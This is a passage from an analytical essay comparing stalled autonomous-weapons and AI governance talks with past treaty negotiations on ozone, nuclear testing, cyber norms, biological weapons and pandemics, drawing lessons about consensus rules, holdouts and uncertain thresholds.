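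The rule also disrupted work that had little to do with AI. Nakamitsu regretted that procedural disputes had prevented the conference from reviewing how governments were carrying out the existing convention, at a time of growing conflict and civilian casualties. A party that objects to one item can hold up the whole agenda, which again mainly harms those who value the forum's work.

### What a vote can add

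Governments also discuss autonomous weapons in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution that asked the convention's parties to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). In October 2026, the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved another resolution. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants binding limits on these weapons, describes it as a call by 163 states to negotiate an instrument. A month later in Geneva, Russia still refused to accept the word "negotiate".

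A vote forces governments to take a position. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States voted against a separate resolution on military AI in 2025, as did Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The United States had supported a similar text a year earlier, but its delegation said this resolution risked starting down a path towards global governance. In a consensus body, the only visible sign of that change of policy might have been a few words missing from the agreed text.

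Article 8 of the convention, which Panama mentioned, might provide a way around a refusal to start negotiations. It lets a majority of the parties, if it numbers at least 18, call a conference to consider a new protocol. But the conference must adopt the protocol in the same manner as the convention, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. The majority could probably begin formal negotiations despite Russia's objection and still be unable to finish them.

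Supporters of a binding protocol would have to go outside the convention to adopt a text by vote, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. Threatening to do so could also improve the terms inside the convention, if the holdouts believed the threat. They have little reason to believe it while governments such as South Africa say they want to stay. The threat would be more credible if the 100 or so supporters agreed, well before 2028, to start talks elsewhere on a fixed date unless the experts had recommended a binding protocol by then.

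## What was different in the negotiations that did move?

Governments that want a binding protocol on autonomous weapons have until 2028 to win over Russia and the United States, or to find wording that both will accept. Negotiators in other fields have faced much the same problem. The table covers five long negotiations outside AI, with two rows for nuclear testing because it produced two treaties.

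| Negotiation | Who refused, and why | Rounds and decision rule | What changed before the holdout moved | What the holdout got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1985–1990 | The European Community, to protect its chemical companies; later India and China, because of the cost | Nine months of formal talks, then regular meetings; consensus in practice, with a vote as a fallback | American pressure, then firm evidence in 1988 and the prospect of substitutes | Smaller first cuts for Europe; ten extra years and a fund for poorer countries |
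| Partial nuclear test ban, 1958–1963 | The Soviet Union, to keep out foreign inspectors | More than 300 meetings; all three powers had to agree | The Cuban missile crisis and a quarrel with China | No inspections, and freedom to test underground |
| Full nuclear test ban, 1994–1996 | India, mainly because the text set no timetable for nuclear disarmament | Over two years of talks by consensus, then a UN vote | India did not move | No concession, but the treaty can't take effect without India |
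| Cyber rules, 2004–2025 | Cuba in 2017, reportedly with Russia and China, over self-defence and the laws of war | Six expert groups and two groups open to all states; consensus | A second forum and softer wording | A disclaimer on the disputed point, and the open forum that Russia wanted |
| Biological weapons inspections, 1995–2001 | The United States, to protect company secrets and defence research | 24 sessions; consensus | A new president took office, and the refusal hardened | No protocol |
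| Pandemic agreement, since 2021 | European countries with large drug companies, over compulsory technology transfer | 13 formal rounds by April 2025; consensus, with a vote possible at adoption | The United States left, and African governments gave way | Transfers only on "mutually agreed" terms |

In most of these cases, the text of the agreement changed more than the holdout's position did. The ozone talks were the only ones in which reluctant governments ended up with much stricter rules than those they had first resisted. The pandemic agreement is also worth following closely, because governments adopted it without settling the hardest question and are still negotiating the answer.

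### Ozone and the split in Washington

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that companies once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists in California proposed that CFCs were drifting into the upper atmosphere and destroying ozone, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The United States and some Nordic countries soon banned them in most spray cans, but a 1985 convention in Vienna set no limits on them. Formal talks on limits began in December 1986.

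Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that the European Community was the main opponent. The Community relied heavily on data from a few companies, including Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, and company executives sat on official delegations. The Americans came across an official European instruction written on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick was not a neutral witness, but the letterhead is unusually direct evidence of where a government's position came from.

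The American government was divided too, and was pressing Europe to accept cuts that much of its own cabinet did not want. In a confidential memo of 9 June, *Domestic Policy Council Meeting on Protocol to Control Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, Benedick (1987) warned that a cabinet meeting in May had failed to resolve "deep agency divisions" over the American position. The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted an automatic second round of cuts, which would bring the total reduction to 50 per cent. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies opposed this and questioned the science.

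The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified records, includes the study that helped to settle the argument. Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, which had been sceptical of regulation, estimated that a freeze and a 20 per cent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the costs. It estimated that the disputed second step would save 78,700 lives and found that it also appeared to be worth its cost.

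On 18 June, Reagan wrote in his diary, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option the State Department supported, and the White House chose not to publicise the decision. The National Security Archive calls what happened in between something of a mystery. The economists' study probably mattered, but so did lobbying by the secretary of state, George Shultz. The Iran-Contra scandal had also weakened the administration's conservatives.

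American law also made a treaty more attractive. Officials expected the courts to force the government to cut CFCs even if the talks failed, which would hurt American companies while their European competitors carried on as before. A strong treaty would at least impose similar costs on both. The United States has no comparable law on AI, so its developers have less reason to want foreign rivals under the same rules.

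The final bargaining in Montreal in September 1987 was mostly between the United States and the European Community. In an oral history published by ADST, which interviews retired diplomats, an American negotiator recalled that Benedick spent most of his time in a back room arguing over a target year and a percentage, while his colleague negotiated the article that would contain them. The governments agreed to freeze consumption, then cut it by 20 per cent from 1993, rising to 50 per cent from 1998. The Community's presidency had passed from Britain to Belgium and then Denmark, which may have helped because both were less protective of the industry.

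The progress that followed is harder to credit to the negotiators. In March 1988 an international panel established that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone had also thinned over populated parts of the Northern Hemisphere. DuPont, the largest American producer, announced within days that it would stop making the main CFCs. European governments soon supported a complete phase-out, and in London in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to complete one by 2000.

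According to Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, CFC producers at first opposed binding rules, then supported them and raced to sell substitutes. The new technology was partly a result of the talks. The substitutes were not ready in 1987, and companies had little reason to pay for them while CFCs remained cheap and legal. The treaty created the market for them.

Some persuasion took place before the formal talks. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) credits a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, with helping to persuade sceptical American companies that the threat was real and that an international agreement was acceptable. The magazine belongs to the American diplomats' association and may be generous to diplomats. The companies could also see regulation coming, which may have influenced them. Still, this is better evidence of learning than the AI summits have produced,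 and the people who changed their minds were industry representatives to whom governments were already listening.

### How poorer countries joined

An Indian diplomat told Benedick early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Richer countries had produced most of the CFCs, while India and China expected to need many more refrigerators. If those two countries had stayed outside the treaty and built their own CFC industries, they could have cancelled much of the reduction.

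The Montreal Protocol gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members and, later, products that contained CFCs. This is the mechanism Barrett described for oil tankers. Poorer members that used few CFCs also had ten extra years to meet the limits.

That was not enough for India and China, so in 1990 governments set up a fund to pay the extra costs of switching. It started with $160 million for three years, and donors agreed to raise this to $240 million if the two countries joined the treaty. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Neither had to accept that the original complaint was wrong, because richer countries were now paying for much of the solution.

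A trade ban makes it more expensive for a government to refuse an agreement, but it can also provoke retaliation. A fund helps when a government objects to the cost of joining. For AI, help with computing power and testing might bring in some members of the Group of 77, but it would do little to win over the United States, whose stated objections are not about money.

Governments also made the rules easy to tighten. Expert panels regularly reviewed the science and the available technology, and members could strengthen limits on chemicals already in the treaty by a two-thirds vote, although in practice they preferred consensus. The stricter limits bound every member that had not left the treaty. A holdout in a later round therefore had much less power than it would have had in the autonomous weapons talks. Benedick reports that the list of controlled chemicals grew from eight to more than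 90.

### A pandemic treaty without its main annex

The World Health Organization's members started negotiating a pandemic agreement in December 2021, while COVID-19 was still spreading. They missed their first deadline in May 2024. IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) counts 13 formal rounds before members settled the text on 16 April 2025.

The last dispute was over technology transfer, which means giving manufacturers elsewhere the knowledge and rights to make vaccines or drugs. Many developing countries wanted governments to be able to compel it in an emergency. Germany and Switzerland, which have large drug companies, reportedly insisted on "mutually agreed" terms, according to Think Global Health's *Negotiators Finalize Terms for the Pandemic Agreement*. The WHO's director-general thanked the Africa Group for its "flexibility" in accepting those terms at the last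 minute.

A footnote settled the disagreement by defining mutually agreed transfers as willing ones while preserving countries' rights under other treaties, including some rights to override patents. This let the companies' home governments call the system voluntary and other governments say they had given nothing away. But Patnaik and Sirohi (2025), in *Countries Choose Consensus on Pandemic Agreement*, thought that developing countries had lost room to make their own policy.

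In the spring of 2025 the United States was also absent for the first time, because Donald Trump had announced that it would leave the WHO. *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (Greenup, Morich and colleagues, 2025) reports that some observers thought its absence made other delegations more constructive. Those observers also mention funding cuts and a sense that global health cooperation was under threat. The change of US president may therefore have helped other countries to agree, though it did not change what the United States wanted. The resulting treaty does not cover the United States, one of the world's largest producers of vaccines.

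In May, Slovakia unexpectedly asked for a vote in committee, claiming that the agreement violated national sovereignty. Slovakia had no veto, and the committee approved the agreement with 124 votes in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. The full assembly adopted the text by consensus the next day.

However, governments had postponed the subject that divided them most: how countries should share samples and genetic data from dangerous pathogens, and what they should get in return. The main agreement sets a few terms, including that participating manufacturers must reserve 20 per cent of their relevant production for the WHO during a pandemic, half as donations and half at affordable prices. An annex is supposed to settle the rest, and no country can sign the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex. The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

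Governments missed the annex's May 2026 deadline too and gave themselves another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two competing models from July. African governments want countries to keep control of their samples and data, with binding duties on users from the start. The European Union prefers to connect existing laboratories and databases under more flexible rules, because it fears that heavy early obligations would slow research and drive users out of the system.

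In the September session, each side made its concession depend on the other's. Some developed countries want access to pathogens that cause smaller outbreaks, but do not want to promise vaccines or drugs until there is a pandemic. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that one developing-country delegate refused to accept any duty to share pathogens as long as that was their position. The report was written for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The drafting marks also became confusing, because some of the text that the organisers had marked in yellow to show emerging agreement was still in brackets.

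The co-chairs spoke of significant progress after the ninth meeting ended on 13 November. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that three more sessions are due between January and March 2027. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that the aim is still to finish in time for the assembly in May.

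Postponing a dispute can be a sensible way to save what governments already agree on. But because nobody can sign the agreement until the annex is settled, every government that dislikes the annex has leverage over the whole agreement. The rule also protects developing countries, since richer ones might otherwise secure the parts they liked and lose interest in the rest. The AI summits had no such rule, so governments could sign in Paris without the risk thresholds planned in Seoul.

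### The inspections that Moscow nearly accepted

The nuclear test talks are the clearest example of a private limit that differed from a public position. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating in Geneva in October 1958. They could detect explosions in the air from a distance, but a small underground test looked much like an earthquake. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, which Soviet delegates called spying.

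In December 1962, Nikita Khrushchev privately offered John F. Kennedy two or three inspections a year, apparently because he believed an American negotiator had hinted at that number. The Americans had been asking for eight to ten, and came down only to seven. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who carried messages between the two leaders, later wrote that Khrushchev complained to him about persuading his ministers to accept three inspections and then being made to look foolish.

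If Cousins's account is right, the Soviets were willing to accept some inspections, but not enough to satisfy the other side. The two sides reached an agreement in July 1963 by dropping underground tests from the ban, which made inspections unnecessary. Dwight Eisenhower had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, but Moscow had rejected it and later versions.

Events outside the talks best explain the change. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both leaders, and Khrushchev was in an open quarrel with China, which opposed the ban. The wish to escape a painful position fits Zartman's theory. Four years of meetings still helped, because the negotiators had come to know the subject well enough to finish a text in Moscow in less than two weeks.

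The ban reduced radioactive fallout, but it did not slow the arms race much. Governments carried out far more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. An AI treaty that covered released models and excluded training inside laboratories would have a similar gap.

Governments resumed negotiating a full ban on nuclear tests in 1994. India blocked the text in August 1996, so Australia got around the consensus rule by taking it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But several nuclear powers had insisted on a clause under which 44 named countries, including India, must all ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, and thirty years after its adoption the treaty is still not in force. Moving a negotiation to another forum is of limited use if the text adopted there still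 lets a single country keep the treaty from taking effect.

### Agreement on cyber rules, rejection on biology

In the UN cyber talks, expert groups from a limited number of countries tried to agree on how states should behave online. The first group failed in 2005, but three later ones succeeded, and by 2015 they had agreed that international law applies in cyberspace and listed 11 voluntary norms. The 2017 group failed to reach agreement. Cuba said publicly that references to self-defence and the laws of war would legitimise military action online, and Russia and China reportedly shared its objections.

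In 2018 the General Assembly voted for two rival processes, a new expert group backed by the United States and a group open to all states backed by Russia. Both reached consensus in 2021. The experts' report mentioned the laws of war again, but noted that they apply only in armed conflict, called for further study and added that recalling them did not encourage conflict. This last point answered Cuba's complaint almost exactly, which suggests that the stated objection was close to the real one.

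Negotiators learned which words caused the trouble and what would make them tolerable, though the talks probably didn't change anyone's view of cyber warfare. They continued the talks through Russia's invasion of Ukraine and agreed in July 2025 to set up a permanent forum. All this was easier because the norms are voluntary. A state that hacks another's power grid breaks a promise but faces no inspection or automatic penalty.

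Governments began talks in 1995 to add inspections to the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no system for checking compliance. By 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a complete draft. That July, the American delegation rejected both the draft and the approach behind it. It argued that inspections would miss determined cheats, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence researchers.

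The change of president from Bill Clinton to George W. Bush six months earlier may partly explain the rejection, but American companies and some officials had already disliked the inspections under Clinton. Other governments also objected to parts of the draft, though they did not have to press their objections once Washington had rejected it. The talks ended without a protocol after six years of regular meetings.

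This is the closest precedent for inspections of AI laboratories, which raise both problems. New technology may eventually weaken the objection. In September 2025, Donald Trump told the General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the biological weapons convention with an AI verification system. That promise is far from a protocol, but in 2001 the United States held that the convention could not be verified in this way at all.

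### An experiment with ten players and a hidden threshold

Unlike historical cases, an experiment can show what happens when only one condition changes, although only in a simplified setting. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether groups could prevent a shared loss, both when they knew how much effort it would take and when they didn't.

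Students played in groups of ten, with ten groups for each version of the game. Each player could give up to 20 chips; ten cost €0.10 each and ten cost €1 each. Every chip given paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group gave fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before deciding, the players proposed a target for the group and announced what they planned to give, but nobody had to keep a promise.

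In the basic version, everyone knew the threshold was 150. In another, they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In a third, the loss was fixed but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In the last version, both the threshold and the loss were uncertain.

Groups that knew the threshold nearly always reached it, even when they did not know how large the loss would be. When the threshold was uncertain, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this and similar experiments and concludes that an uncertain threshold makes catastrophe "all but guaranteed".

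The payoffs explain why. If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, a player who spends €1 on that chip avoids losing €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, one more chip in that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to her, and the chip itself returns 5 cents, so she gets 20 cents for her €1. The chip is worth €2 to the ten players together, but each would rather somebody else paid for it.

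When the threshold is known, the players are in a coordination game like the one about test formats, because anyone who gives too little will suffer the disaster. Barrett, in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, writes that in such a case "nature herself enforces an agreement". If the threshold is uncertain, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

Cooperation can succeed while some uncertainty remains. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, predicted that cooperation would succeed below a certain level of uncertainty and fail above it, and their results strongly supported this. With the payoffs described here, the dividing line is a range about 16 chips wide. Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 50 would raise the value of a €1 chip to its buyer from 20 cents to only 35. Science could therefore reduce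 the uncertainty a great deal without visibly changing behaviour, and a small further reduction could then allow cooperation to succeed.

This reading of the summits' neglect of the International AI Safety Report is more hopeful, but AI may be a long way from the dividing line. Governments disagree about both which dangers matter and how close those dangers are. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers asking an expert council to decide when a limit on AI development could safely be relaxed. He expects that governments might reject the council's judgement because, for instance, they give more weight to unemployment than to loss of control, or because they are less cautious than the experts.

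Regulators can set a threshold themselves. Belfield notes that 10²⁶ operations in training became a common trigger for extra scrutiny, as a proxy for dangerous abilities that developers often discover only after training. The threshold is precise, but crossing it does not make a model suddenly dangerous. A government that exceeds the limit may suffer no harm and gain a better model, so other governments would have to impose a penalty in place of the disaster that follows in the experiment. An agreed number can still make violations easier to recognise.

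Negotiators agreed on the ozone treaty without knowing how much chlorine was dangerous. Chlorine over Antarctica had tripled with no visible effect before it passed two parts per billion and the seasonal ozone collapse began. In 1987, most scientists still regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly. But American economists put the benefits of the first cuts at about 100 times their cost, so the exact threshold hardly mattered. Similarly, a government that thought AI testing was clearly worth its cost at home would have less need for a known threshold.

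The experiment leaves out much of what makes diplomacy difficult. The players were equal and risked small sums, and none had a parliament or an industry to satisfy. Leaders in Washington and Beijing may also expect to win a race by giving less, an incentive the players did not have.

### A small sample and a faster technology

Five negotiations are too few to separate the causes. In the ozone case, new evidence, commercial interests, American pressure and a fund all made agreement more likely within the same few years. Leadership changed just before the biological weapons talks failed, and again just before the cyber agreements of 2021. These cases are also well known partly because of how they ended. Many other talks faded away without a treaty or a memorable rejection, and including them might make patience look less useful.

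AI is moving faster than most of these negotiations did. Finke cites estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and that the fastest construction of a major AI data centre took around four months. The partial test ban took nearly five years, and the biological weapons talks lasted more than six before they collapsed. An AI agreement that took as long to negotiate might regulate systems nobody used any more. The ozone negotiators agreed on modest limits in nine months and tightened them later, which is probably the easiest part of their method to copy.

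Private ownership is another difference, though not from every earlier case. In 1963 the negotiating governments owned the weapons they were testing and could order the tests to stop. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies increasingly control the leading AI models and the direction of research. CFC producers were also private, and there were few of them, much as Belfield expects frontier AI rules to concern only five to ten companies. But DuPont could sell its customers something else in place of CFCs, while an AI company that gave up its most capable model would have no obvious substitute to sell unless customers or regulators came to value a safer model more than a stronger one.

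Evidence on private limits also takes a long time to become public. The National Security Archive published the economists' ozone study in 2024, 37 years after it helped to change American policy. Only the governments involved can read the equivalent papers on AI for now, so the comparison is between once-secret records from the older talks and press conferences from the current ones.
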